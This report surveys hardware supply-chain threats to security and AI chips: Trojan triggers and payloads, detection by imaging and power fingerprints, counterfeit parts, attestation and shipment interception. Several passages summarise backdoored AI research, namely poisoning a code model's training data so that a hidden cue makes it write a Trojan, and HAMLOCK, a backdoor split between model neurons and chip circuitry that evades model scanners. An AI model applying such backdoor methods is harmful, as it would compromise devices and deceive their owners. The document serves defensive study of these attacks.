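A typical Trojan has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a small circuit that detects a rare event, such as a particular 64-bit value on an internal connection, a specific sequence of values, or a counter reaching a set number. The payload is what the chip then does. In a security processor, it could copy a secret key to memory that ordinary software can read, or make every signature check succeed. In an AI accelerator, it could change the model's answers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists slower performance, floods of false positives and lower accuracy among the aims of attacks on AI systems, and a payload could serve any of these aims.

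Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active. They need less circuitry, but anyone who tests the affected function will probably notice them.

### Who could insert one

Engineers describe a new chip in code, buy ready-made blocks for common functions, and use design software to turn the code and blocks into a layout, the geometric plan of every transistor and wire. A foundry then makes the chip from the layout. An attacker could tamper with the chip at any of these steps, but would have different knowledge and control at each.

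| Entry point | What the attacker knows | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design block | The block in full, but little about the chip around it | The block's code |
| Design software | Nothing about the chip in advance, so the program has to recognise a target by itself | The program, or the library of standard parts it uses |
| Insider at the design firm | The whole design and the planned tests | A change that gets past colleagues' review |
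| Foundry, or someone who intercepts the files | The finished layout, without an explanation of it | The layout files or the masks that print them |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), ranks the threat from combinations of these attackers on a scale where 10 means that all of them are working together. The threat falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so the paper treats a malicious designer as the greater danger. The scores give only the order of the threats, not how much they differ. According to the paper, a designer can choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to hit, whereas a manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which makes the Trojan easier to find. The paper also calls testing a critical stage, because an attacker who compromised it could let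 chips reach the market without proper testing.

In 2016, Yang, Hicks and colleagues published A2, an analogue Trojan that a foundry could add to the empty space of a finished layout, with a trigger as small as a single logic gate. A capacitor collects a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills and flips a stored bit, which gives an ordinary program full control of the processor. The team manufactured a processor containing A2. The attack worked, and ordinary benchmark programs didn't trigger it. *T-TER* (2019) proposed defending against this kind of Trojan by surrounding the connections most worth attacking with tamper-evident wiring.

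*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) points out that one foundry employee with access to the layout files could make a malicious change to a chip, as could an outsider who broke into the portal where customers submit designs. The rest of the foundry wouldn't need to take part, and production would carry on normally. EEJournal reports that researchers at Tallinn University of Technology have also shown that an attacker can add a Trojan to a chip's mask set.

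Design software is a newer concern because engineers increasingly use AI to write chip code. Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security*, counted 21 papers on such uses of AI in 2023 and about 250 in 2025. An attacker who poisons a model's training data could make it write a Trojan whenever a request contains a hidden cue. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) presents a defence that works while the model is writing. It remained effective with 1 to 10 percent of the training data poisoned, on models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The paper leaves defending against cues hidden in the functional requirements to future work.

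### Why ordinary tests miss a Trojan

Factories test chips for accidental faults, and an accidental fault isn't trying to hide. Suppose that a Trojan acts only when one particular value of *w* bits appears, and that testers apply *n* random values. The chance that at least one of them sets it off is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - 2^{-w}\right)^n \approx \frac{n}{2^w}$$

The approximation holds when *n* is much smaller than 2^*w*. A trillion tests, which would take about 17 minutes at a billion a second, give these chances:

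| Trigger width *w* | Possible values | Chance that a trillion random tests hit the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | Practically certain |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | About 60 percent |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | About 0.35 percent |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | About 5 in 100 million |

Testers would need about 400 years at the same speed for an even chance of hitting the 64-bit trigger. The attacker knows the value and needs only one attempt. Testers who hit the trigger would also have to notice the payload, and a payload that leaks a key may leave every test result correct.

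Testers can improve on random testing by concentrating on signals that rarely change, but an insider can see which signals the tests cover and use others for the trigger. Tests that last minutes will also miss a time-based trigger, such as a counter set to go off after a thousand hours of use.

Many chips also contain built-in self-test circuits, which compress a long series of results into a short signature and compare it with the expected one. Different results can occasionally produce the same signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that an attacker can design a Trojan so that the altered chip still produces the expected signature. An attacker at the factory can also alter a circuit added to detect Trojans.

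### Imaging a chip and comparing it with the design

The most direct way to detect malicious changes made during manufacture is to take a chip apart, photograph its lowest layers with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout. Chips consist mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one logical operation, so the comparison can be done cell by cell.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran the best-known test of this method in 2023, described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. They had four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the original design files. Since they couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, Moos altered the design files, and the other researchers searched for the mismatches without knowing what or where they were. They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre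 chip, where a speck of dust can hide a row of cells. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, roughly one in 3,000, few enough that a person could check them by hand.

The 2023 team hoped that better microscopes and cleaner rooms would remove the misses. Dorschel and colleagues, who include three members of that team, used the same images to test whether the misses came from the image quality or from the cells themselves. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to reduce noise and recorded the positions of its vias, the small vertical contacts visible as bright dots. They then scored how closely the dots matched in every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, where a score of 1 is an exact match.

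| Process | Average similarity | Pairs that score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

Most of the pairs of cells that look most alike have opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that inverts it. Sharper pictures of the same kind wouldn't separate them. The improved method found every change from the 2023 test, including the three that the first team had missed, but that test used random swaps. The first team's result of 37 out of 40 is therefore better evidence about catching a careless attacker than about catching one who chooses look-alike cells.

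Dorschel and colleagues showed in simulation how a careful attacker could sabotage Ibex, a small processor core with a published design. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the core treat every program as fully privileged, with no change to the wiring. This would let software bypass secure boot and read stored keys. The team did not manufacture the altered designs. The Trojan is always active, so it would become evident as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A version with a trigger would need many more altered cells.

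Designers can forbid the nine cell types in the five matching pairs, so that an attacker has no look-alike to swap in. In the 28-nanometre design, this increased area by only 0.013 percent and power by 0.022 percent. It doesn't stop a foundry from changing the chemical doping of individual transistors, which ordinary microscope images don't show. The data also don't cover features smaller than 28 nanometres, and AI accelerators use much smaller ones. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, but their 28-nanometre data come from only one library.

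Imaging destroys the chip, so it can only cover a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a foundry could use a separate mask to put the Trojan into a small part of a batch. If one chip in a hundred has it, imaging five chips has only about a 5 percent chance of finding it. Some methods leave the chip intact, but the sharpest needs X-rays from a particle accelerator.

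### Power and timing fingerprints

Extra circuitry uses a little power and can slow nearby signals. Testers can measure power use and signal delay on every chip without damaging it, then compare the readings with those from a reference chip known to be clean. Obtaining a clean reference is difficult if the same foundry made it. One solution is to measure a few chips, take them apart to confirm that they match the layout, and use their readings as the reference.

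This method works best against large Trojans. Two honest chips of the same type already differ slightly, and that difference can mask a small Trojan. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan that would add about 0.004 percent to the power of one AI accelerator. The same circuit would add 1.1 percent to the power of a much smaller accelerator, and a larger version would add 3.4 percent, which testers might well notice. Fingerprinting is therefore better suited to a simple security chip than to a GPU. A Trojan that replaces cells without adding any may change the readings even less, though Dorschel and colleagues didn't measure this.

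### Checks before manufacture

A formal check is a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property, such as "no user program can read this key". The proof covers every input, so hiding a malicious circuit behind a 64-bit trigger does not defeat it. But someone has to think of the property first, and large designs can exceed what the proof software can handle. A proof about the design also does not cover changes made at the foundry.

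AI can help with the first difficulty. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an automated workflow examined part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The workflow identified what needed protecting, proposed a threat, and wrote and ran the tests. Of 31 requests without any proof of permission, 30 reached other parts of the accelerator and one went to an unused address.

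The missing access check that the workflow found is a design weakness, not a Trojan. Whether an attacker could exploit it depends on the rest of the chip, since another component might block unauthorized requests before they reach the accelerator. Hasan and colleagues insist that simulation or formal proof must support the AI's output.

Another approach is to train software on examples of Trojans so that it can flag suspicious gates in a design. The results look worse as tests get closer to real conditions. In one early study, the software found 82.6 percent of Trojan gates, but *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) calculates that about 95 percent of the gates it flagged were not part of a Trojan. The best new method in the paper's comparison cut false alarms from 35 to 4.7 per thousand gates. At that rate, a design with a million gates would still produce about 4,700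 false alarms to check by hand.

Most of these studies use Trust-Hub, a public collection of small circuits with known Trojans. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) shows that two common detection methods do worse on Trust-Hub circuits when their training data include no circuits from the same family. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that representative detectors failed to find harmless Trojan-like patterns inserted into much larger designs.

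These tools also assume that each standard cell performs the function it is named for. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) automatically generated Trojans inside the cells. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, they argue that designers should validate the cell library as well as the connections between cells.

### A Trojan split between model and chip

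Amgain and colleagues designed HAMLOCK, an attack on the custom AI chips in cars and in cameras and other small devices. The attacker makes a small change to the model and another to the chip, and neither is harmful alone.

In the model, the attacker adjusts one to three neurons so that they give unusually high values when a small pattern, such as a coloured square, appears in an image. On its own, the model still classifies the image correctly. A circuit in the chip checks a few bits of those neurons' values and, when they cross a threshold, raises the score of the answer the attacker wants. The comparison needs very little circuitry because the model has already recognised the pattern.

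The experiments used four sets of images. On ordinary hardware, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for at most 0.6 percent of the marked images. With the Trojan simulated, it gave that answer for all of them in the one-neuron versions and for 93 to 100 percent in the three-neuron version. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Two tools that scan models for back doors found nothing, and after the model was retrained, the attack still worked at least 89 percent of the time. Detectors that look for suspicious inputs did no better than chance, although two of them easily caught an older attack that hides entirely in the model.

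A customer can't establish that a device is free of tampering by scanning only the model. Black-box tests on the combined system also failed, partly because testers don't know which pattern to look for.

The evidence on the hardware side is much weaker. Amgain and colleagues used commercial design software to calculate the circuit's size for a 45-nanometre process, but made no chip. They argue that hardware tests would miss the circuit, but did not run any. They also exclude commercial GPUs. Their attacker can edit the model's weights and controls the chip vendor's hardware and software. Such an attacker could probably change the model's answers through the vendor's software alone, so the circuit would mainly be worth adding if the customer inspected that software closely.

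### How likely is it?

There is very little public evidence of hardware Trojans in the field. Tech Design Forum's *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures* states that there is no publicly disclosed case of anyone deploying one without the chip designer's knowledge. The known examples are back doors that designers put in themselves. Amgain and colleagues cite two real incidents to show that the threat they describe is practical, but neither is clearly a Trojan deployed without the designer's knowledge. In one, researchers found a hidden way into a military-grade programmable chip. In the other, researchers defeated a Cisco start-up safeguard by exploiting a weakness in it.

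In the most famous allegation, Bloomberg reported in October 2018 that China had planted tiny chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro to spy on more than 30 American organisations, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg said it had 17 sources, according to SecurityWeek's *UK, US Security Agencies Deny Investigating Chinese Spy Chips*. Apple (2018) said that repeated internal investigations had found no evidence for the claims. Amazon and Supermicro also denied the story, but Bloomberg stood by it (Fortune, 2018). The US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial*.

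In December, Supermicro (2018) announced that an outside firm had tested a sample of its motherboards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. A sample chosen for the accused company is weak evidence about whether a few targeted machines were altered. The security expert Schneier (2018) argued more convincingly in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* that if somebody had implanted chips in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. Bloomberg published a second article in 2021 with more detail about alleged secret investigations. Fortune (2021) considered it better than the first but quoted a security specialist who objected to its "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Nobody has publicly confirmed the original claim.

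Schneier also argued that there are easier, more effective and less obvious ways to put back doors into networking equipment. Incidents involving AI software support this. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and collected files from the machines that installed it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face. By contrast, a chip attacker has to wait months for the chip to be manufactured, can't correct a mistake, and doesn't know for certain where each chip will end up.

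Trojans may have gone undetected because hardly anybody can look for them, so the lack of detections is weak evidence that none exist. For somebody who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that a Trojan campaign existed, the lack of detections should lower the estimate to about 9.5 percent if defenders would detect 5 percent of campaigns, or to about 1 percent if they would detect 90 percent. The true detection rate seems closer to 5 percent, given how few chips anyone images.

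The reply is much weaker against the argument from cost, which rests on what attackers are known to do. For a hospital or a workshop, leaked keys and old firmware are very probably larger risks than a Trojan. Trojans are a greater concern for a defence ministry, or for a government that relies on chips to check another country's compliance, because the opponent may be a state with influence over a supplier. They also become more attractive by comparison as secure boot and attestation make software attacks harder.

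### Open designs

Most security chips have secret designs, so their customers can't check them for Trojans. Two projects try to change this by publishing their designs. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a complete security chip. Caliptra, begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a root-of-trust block that chip makers can build into their own processors and accelerators.

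Publishing a chip's design helps protect against malicious changes made at the design stage, because outsiders can read the code, run formal checks on it and search for back doors. Buyers of a design block then don't have to take the seller's word that it is safe. But a public design is hardly safer than a private one if nobody examines it.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't protect the manufactured chip from tampering. OpenTitan uses the Ibex core, which Dorschel and colleagues altered by swapping two or three cells, a change that nobody could have found by reading the published code. Customers can't check a chip by rebuilding it, as they can with open software. An outsider could image the chip, but would need the layout to compare it with, and foundries normally keep the details of their cell libraries confidential. An open design also makes it easier for an attacker at the foundry to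 work out which cells matter.

Caliptra covers only its own block, so the rest of a GPU remains as closed as before. If many vendors adopt the block, a flaw that reviewers miss will affect all of them.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend that the firm ordering the chip start with cheap measures: signing the layout files so that the foundry can detect changes made in transit, restricting who can open them, logging every change, and forbidding look-alike cells. Routine functional and power tests come next. Imaging is the only one of these checks that can catch a swapped cell whatever its trigger, but they reserve it for designs that justify the expense.

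## Counterfeit, recycled and relabelled parts

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan campaign, but buyers find counterfeit parts hundreds of times a year. The sellers usually want money and don't care what the parts protect. Counterfeit parts can still disable a safeguard, because a worn-out chip sold as new can fail in a safety controller even if nobody intended sabotage.

### Kinds of counterfeit

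*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes seven types of counterfeit chip. It cites a figure that recycled parts (used chips sold as new) and remarked parts (chips with false text on the package) made up more than 80 percent of incidents. The other types are overproduced chips, rejects, clones, parts with forged paperwork and tampered parts, including those with Trojans. One chip can belong to several types, and some recent counterfeits have no chip inside the package.

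| Type | What the buyer receives | What it can do to a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip from a scrapped board | It fails early, perhaps together with others from the same scrap |
| Remarked | A lower grade, an older date or another brand | It works on the test bench and fails in a hot cabinet |
| Overproduced | Extra chips that a factory made without the designer's permission | Hidden defects, and perhaps no valid identity |
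| Reject | A chip that failed the factory's tests | One function doesn't work, possibly one that nobody uses until an emergency |
| Clone | A copy of the design | Security functions may be missing, and the claimed identity is false |
| Forged paperwork | A part of unknown origin with a certificate | An assessor approves a device on a false basis |
| Empty package | Plastic or fibreglass | Nothing works, which may go unnoticed if the part is a spare on a shelf |

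Overproduced chips are the hardest to recognise because they come from the right factory and follow the right design. According to *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), a foundry that sells such chips illegally is not obliged to validate them extensively.

Recycled chips are slower and less reliable than new ones. In a simulation that Guin and colleagues describe, one signal path slowed by about 10 percent in its first year of use and by about 17 percent over four years. A chip that has slowed this much may give wrong results at full speed if its designer left little timing margin. DSIAC's *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain* lists a case in which parts in the C-130J military transport aircraft were Samsung chips from the 1990s that a company in China had recycled and re-marked. Samsung said "it is not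 possible to project the reliability" of used parts.

Counterfeits can also undo redundancy without anyone noticing. In autumn 2024, nearly every student in an electronics course at Oklahoma State University received a fake TL074, a common amplifier chip, although the university had bought from a reputable vendor. Mehraban, Azmeen-ur-Rahman and Hu (2025), in *WIP*, tested six of the suspect chips and found that they all performed alike, whatever the maker or date code on the package. If a duplicated safety circuit uses two brands of chip that are really the same fake, its two channels share nearly all their failures and the second adds almost no protection.

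### What ERAI's reports count

ERAI, a private American organisation, collects reports of suspect parts and shares them with the industry. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counted 748 parts in 2025, 29.1 percent fewer than in 2024. The 2024 total of 1,055 included a single batch of 248 fan assemblies from the US government. Without that batch, the fall was 7.4 percent.

Programmable logic chips, whose circuits the customer configures after purchase, were the largest group, at more than 15 percent of the reports. Obsolete parts made up 60 percent, which is a risk for anyone maintaining old machines. But 36 percent were still in active production, so buyers can't avoid counterfeits just by avoiding discontinued parts.

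About 69 percent of the 748 parts were suspected counterfeits, and the rest had failed some test without other signs of forgery. Of the suspected counterfeits, 24 percent had passed an electrical test and 12 percent had failed one. Most of the remainder presumably had no electrical result on file. The two-to-one ratio of passes to failures doesn't show how often electrical tests miss fakes, because ERAI doesn't classify a part as a suspected counterfeit on an electrical failure alone, so some of the fakes that the tests caught are in the other group. Akhoundov also thinks the true share of passes is higher, since companies often leave successful results out of their reports.

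None of these totals measures how common counterfeits are. Reporting is voluntary, and 80 percent of the reports came from independent distributors and test laboratories. Chip makers supplied 4 percent, and firms that build finished equipment under their own brand supplied less than 1 percent. A dead controller that a hospital throws away without reporting is not counted. Each entry also seems to represent a part number, which could cover a handful of chips or many thousands. Guin and colleagues cite an older estimate that counterfeits make up around 1 percent of semiconductor sales, but that estimate isn't based on a more complete count either.

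Worldwide chip sales rose by about 26 percent in 2025 while the reports fell. Akhoundov suggests this was partly because high-end AI components, which accounted for roughly 35 percent of the growth, are harder to counterfeit, since they are complex and subject to regulatory controls. This is plausible for the AI chips but explains only part of the gap, because sales would still have grown by about 17 percent without them.

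ERAI listed 165 capacitors during the capacitor shortage of 2019 and only 6 in 2024, which is one clear effect of scarcity. Among parts still in production, its 2024 data included more than twice as many readily available ones as ones with long delivery times. Akhoundov, in *2024 Annual Report*, took this as a sign that availability may matter less than people assume. In an ordinary year, though, most parts are readily available, so their larger count doesn't show that each one is riskier.

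### Memory, graphics cards and network switches

The memory shortage of 2026 led counterfeiters to sell fake modules of DDR5, the current generation of working memory. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers are selling fake DDR5 with empty plastic chips* (2026) reports that in May a Japanese buyer cut open chips from a laptop module and found only plastic or fibreglass. The module's label named Samsung, but the markings on the chips named SK hynix. Desktop modules usually have a metal heat spreader over the chips, which would hide such a mismatch.

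In August, another buyer took the heat spreader off a supposed Kingston DDR5 module and found older DDR4 chips with new markings, soldered to a DDR5 board. The module didn't work, according to Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026). *Fake DDR5 sticks with dummy plastic chips are the latest RAM scam* (Thubron, 2026) describes a similar swap in a kit that Amazon itself sold and shipped, apparently after a fraudulent return, so buying from a large retailer doesn't fully protect buyers.

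Counterfeit memory modules that do not work at all mostly just cost the buyer money, because the machine won't start. Working copies are harder to notice. V-Color, a memory brand, told Tom's Hardware that customers had seen copies of its products whose boards and heat spreaders looked identical to the originals (*Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales*, 2026). V-Color had not examined a copy and couldn't tell which chips they contained.

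Graphics cards are counterfeited too. *Almost perfect forgery*, from heise online, describes a dead Asus RTX 4090 that a customer sent to an American repair specialist. Its processor came from the previous generation, the RTX 3000 series. Somebody had marked it with the correct code for an RTX 4090 and had apparently sanded and relabelled the memory chips as well. The specialist, who moves processors between cards for a living, didn't spot the fake at first and concluded that only a graphics-card factory could do such work. The outlet links such fakes to AI demand. Workshops move the processors and memory from gaming cards to new boards for data centres, and sellers then sometimes pass on the emptied cards.

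The fakes in these cases were either parts used around data-centre accelerators or cheaper related products that small laboratories use instead. None was a data-centre accelerator itself, which fits Akhoundov's view.

The Cisco case shows most clearly how a counterfeit can defeat a safeguard. Onur Aksoy, a Florida resident, ran at least 19 companies that sold tens of thousands of network devices from China and Hong Kong as new Cisco equipment. Most were older, cheaper Cisco models, some of them discarded, that counterfeiters had altered to look like expensive new ones. The counterfeiters often added pirated software and components to get around Cisco's licence checks and hardware authentication. The devices reached hospitals, schools and the US military, including platforms that support fighter aircraft. In May 2024 a federal judge sentenced Aksoy to 78 months in prison, and he agreed to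 pay Cisco $100 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison*, 2024).

Enforcement was slow. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments to Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022, and after a seizure Aksoy often ordered from the same supplier again.

In a separate case in autumn 2019, an IT company's counterfeit Cisco switches failed after a software upgrade, and the company asked the security firm F-Secure to examine them. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) reports that one of the switches worked only because it exploited a previously unknown flaw in a security component to bypass secure boot, Cisco's start-up check. The F-Secure team looked for back doors and concluded with reasonable confidence that there were none.

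The counterfeiters probably bypassed secure boot only to make the copy run. But the owner was left with a switch that had no working start-up check, and had no warning until an upgrade went wrong.

### Inspecting a part, cheapest test first

Test laboratories commonly follow AS6171, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. According to PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessing laboratories, testing starts with the cheapest and easiest effective inspections and builds on their results. The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, though the price of an electrical test varies greatly with the chip.

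Inspectors first compare labels, date codes and purchase records, and search databases such as ERAI's for earlier problems. Sometimes the quantity on sale is enough to show that some parts are counterfeit. Omnetics, a connector maker, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever manufactured. But paperwork is easy to forge, and Aksoy's lawyer answered Cisco's complaints with forged documents.

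The inspector then examines the parts under low magnification. Used chips may have bent pins, solder residue, scratches or a faint trace of the old text under the new. Guin and colleagues show an Intel chip with the mark of a heat sink still on it. But staff at Oklahoma State failed for four years to recognise fake TL074s by eye, and the differences in the logo became clear only under a microscope.

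Counterfeiters often sand off a chip's original markings and cover the scratches with a new black coating. In a solvent test, an inspector rubs the package with acetone, and some of that coating may come off on the swab. Some coatings resist solvents, so AS6171 also calls for scraping the surface with a blade, as ACT's *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081* (2017) explains. Neither test detects rejects or overproduced chips that still have their original markings.

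An X-ray image shows the chip and its wires inside the closed package, so it would expose the plastic memory chips at once. It can also reveal chips of two different sizes in what should be a uniform batch. However, a used chip of the right type can look normal in the image. X-ray fluorescence identifies materials, so it can find lead in the coating of pins that should have none.

Electrical tests find faults that the package hides, and ACT, a test laboratory, considers them the best way to catch rejects and salvaged chips. Mehraban and colleagues measured the current that 21 TL074 amplifier chips drew while idle. The genuine ones averaged 1.89 milliamps per amplifier and the eight counterfeits 0.42, with so little spread that a cut-off at 0.63 separated the two groups unusually cleanly. When students used the test the following spring, some fakes passed it and then failed in the circuit,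 probably because they came from other batches. A threshold based on eight fakes may therefore miss fakes in the next delivery.

The last step is to open the package and inspect the chip, which destroys the part. A wrong or missing chip can be conclusive on its own. Recycled and overproduced parts contain the right chip, however, so finding it doesn't rule them out.

The SAE AS6171 standard lists 69 kinds of defect that may indicate a counterfeit, and its default set of ten tests aims for 65 percent confidence in detecting them (Azarian, 2022). Tampered parts were outside its scope at the time, so a certificate under the standard didn't mean that a part had been checked for Trojans.

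Recycled chips that still work need a different approach, because their only defect is age. Guin and colleagues describe an experiment on 313 microprocessors, in which researchers trained a classifier on 49 electrical measurements of new chips and then aged the chips artificially. The classifier separated new from aged chips without error, but it relied on the manufacturer's own measurements of new chips, which a buyer rarely has. *FedEDAuth* (2026) describes a newer technique that avoids the need for a known-good sample by briefly ageing the suspect chip and estimating its earlier use from the pattern of bit errors.

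Designers can also build an age gauge into the chip, using two small oscillators. One operates whenever the chip is running, while the other stays nearly idle. Wear slows the first, so the difference between their frequencies indicates roughly how long the chip has been in use. This doesn't help with parts already in circulation, and most of ERAI's reports concern parts that are no longer made.

### How many parts to test

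Laboratories usually test a sample, because testing every chip is expensive and some tests destroy it. If a fraction *f* of a large delivery is fake and a laboratory picks *n* parts at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one fake is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1 percent of parts are fake, a buyer who tests 50 has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of finding at least one. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the supply is free of fakes. The buyer would have to test 299 parts for a 95 percent chance of finding a fake.

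| Share of fakes | Chance that 50 parts include one | Parts needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 2,995 |
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 299 |
| 5 percent | 92 percent | 59 |
| 10 percent | 99.5 percent | 29 |

The formula assumes that the test recognises every fake. If it catches only 65 percent, the share of parts it would flag as fake falls from 1 to 0.65 percent, the chance of finding a fake among 50 parts drops to 28 percent, and the buyer needs to test 460 parts. The 65 percent in AS6171 refers to defects, not whole parts, so this is only an illustration. A fake with several defects would be easier to catch.

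Fakes are often concentrated in a delivery, which makes them easier to find by sampling. When nearly every chip is fake, as at Oklahoma State, testing two or three is enough. Sampling works poorly when someone has mixed a few fakes into a genuine batch. AS6171 accepts no failures, so one suspect part halts testing of the whole lot until the customer decides what to do.

### Checking the chip's key

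If a chip has a device key, a buyer can check the chip's identity by having it sign a random number and confirming that the chip's maker certified the key. A clone fails this check because it doesn't have the key, even if it copies the circuit. Relabelling a chip doesn't change its certificate, so the key won't match the new label. The check works as long as nobody has stolen a key.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already prove their identity in this way, as part of attestation. For its network-switch trays, Nvidia describes a chain that runs from its root certificate to a separate certificate for each manufacturing facility, which certifies the individual devices.

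The check also removes the sampling problem. The *OpenPcc* prototype takes about two seconds per attestation, so at that speed a buyer could check all 299 installed GPUs in about ten minutes of computing time without destroying any.

A factory that overproduces chips and also controls the certifying equipment could give the extra chips valid identities, unless the designer compares the number of certificates with the number of chips it ordered.

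A question on Nvidia's developer forum, *GPU authenticity*, shows the limits of the check. A buyer had two second-hand H100 cards of the kind that plugs into an ordinary server slot. Both showed up as the other version of the H100, which mounts on a special server board, and both had warranty stickers that the buyer didn't recognise. The reply was that a successful attestation would indicate a real H100 chip. The attestation would still succeed if someone had moved the chip from one kind of board to another and got it to work.

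The key is inside the GPU, so it authenticates that piece of silicon but not the board, the power circuits or the cooling. It also contains no record of how many years the chip has run. It doesn't authenticate the memory either. O'Gara and colleagues note that an accelerator consists of separable parts, including compute and memory chips, and that an attacker may exploit the connections between them without altering the main chip.

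Attestation is also awkward for a casual buyer, who needs a server with a suitable Intel or AMD processor, a confidential virtual machine and the GPU in confidential mode. Nvidia provides attestation for its confidential-computing products, which don't include the RTX 4090, so the owner of the forged card couldn't have used it.

Small components such as amplifiers, capacitors and relays have no key, so they can't sign anything, and a robot's safety controller contains many of them. Inspection and careful purchasing remain the only defences for these parts. Guin and colleagues cite advice from the US chip industry to buy only from the maker or its authorised distributors, but add that authorised distributors have come across counterfeits too.

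### Repaired accelerators

Roughly a dozen workshops in Shenzhen repair Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs. The United States has barred exports of these GPUs to China since 2022, and they arrive through smuggling and other unofficial channels. According to Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China*, which draws on Reuters reporting from July 2025, one specialist refurbished as many as 500 AI GPUs a month. A repair cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800), or roughly a tenth of the card's original value. The work ranged from resoldering to replacing the high-bandwidth memory.

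Repair shops probably get most of their replacement memory from dead cards, because the three manufacturers sell nearly all of their memory to chip designers. A repaired H100 could therefore contain its original processor, memory from another card and new power components, and it would pass Nvidia's identity check.

This isn't fraudulent if the owner knows, but selling the card as new is counterfeiting. The accounts from Shenzhen describe repairs for existing owners and don't document such sales. The opportunity for such fraud is clear, though. Accelerators typically last two to five years under constant load, so a card used for three years may be close to failure while its certificate is still valid.

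For a confidential AI service, a worn GPU mainly threatens availability, because a card that fails doesn't expose the prompts. The risk is larger for a buyer whose main and backup cards come from the same worn-out cluster. Before accepting a used card, such a buyer could copy the Shenzhen specialist, which runs every repaired GPU in a test room of 256 servers set up like a customer's cluster.

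## Tampering by someone who can touch the machine

A new server that someone has opened and altered can pass an identity check, as a repaired H100 can, because its chips and their certificates are genuine. The check can pass even if there is an extra part beside the chips. Carriers, data-centre technicians and repair workers all have the opportunity to add one, as does anyone who can order them to, such as a government.

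### Interception of shipments

The best-documented case comes from a June 2010 National Security Agency (NSA) document that Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. According to the document, the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, installed implants that later contacted the agency, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive protested to President Obama. In 2015 another Cisco executive said the firm had begun shipping some customers' orders to unrelated addresses so that interceptors couldn't tell whose they were.

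The document is good evidence that a state has done this, but it doesn't show how often, or whether any implant had to get past a safeguard such as secure boot.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. In one shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips, trackers were reportedly on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers. Whoever put a tracker inside a server could also have put in something that, unlike a tracker, weakens a safeguard.

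There seems to be no public case of anyone intercepting an AI server in transit and altering it to defeat its confidential computing. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) mentions planting devices in transit as a way to attack a confidential server, but only as a possibility. Bloomberg's unconfirmed story about Supermicro motherboards described tampering at the factory, not in transit.

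Interception also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to find the right shipment, alter it and reseal it without causing a suspicious delay. This makes it better suited to a few chosen targets. Most owners should probably worry more about the people who visit the machine after it arrives.

### Why memory is the weak point

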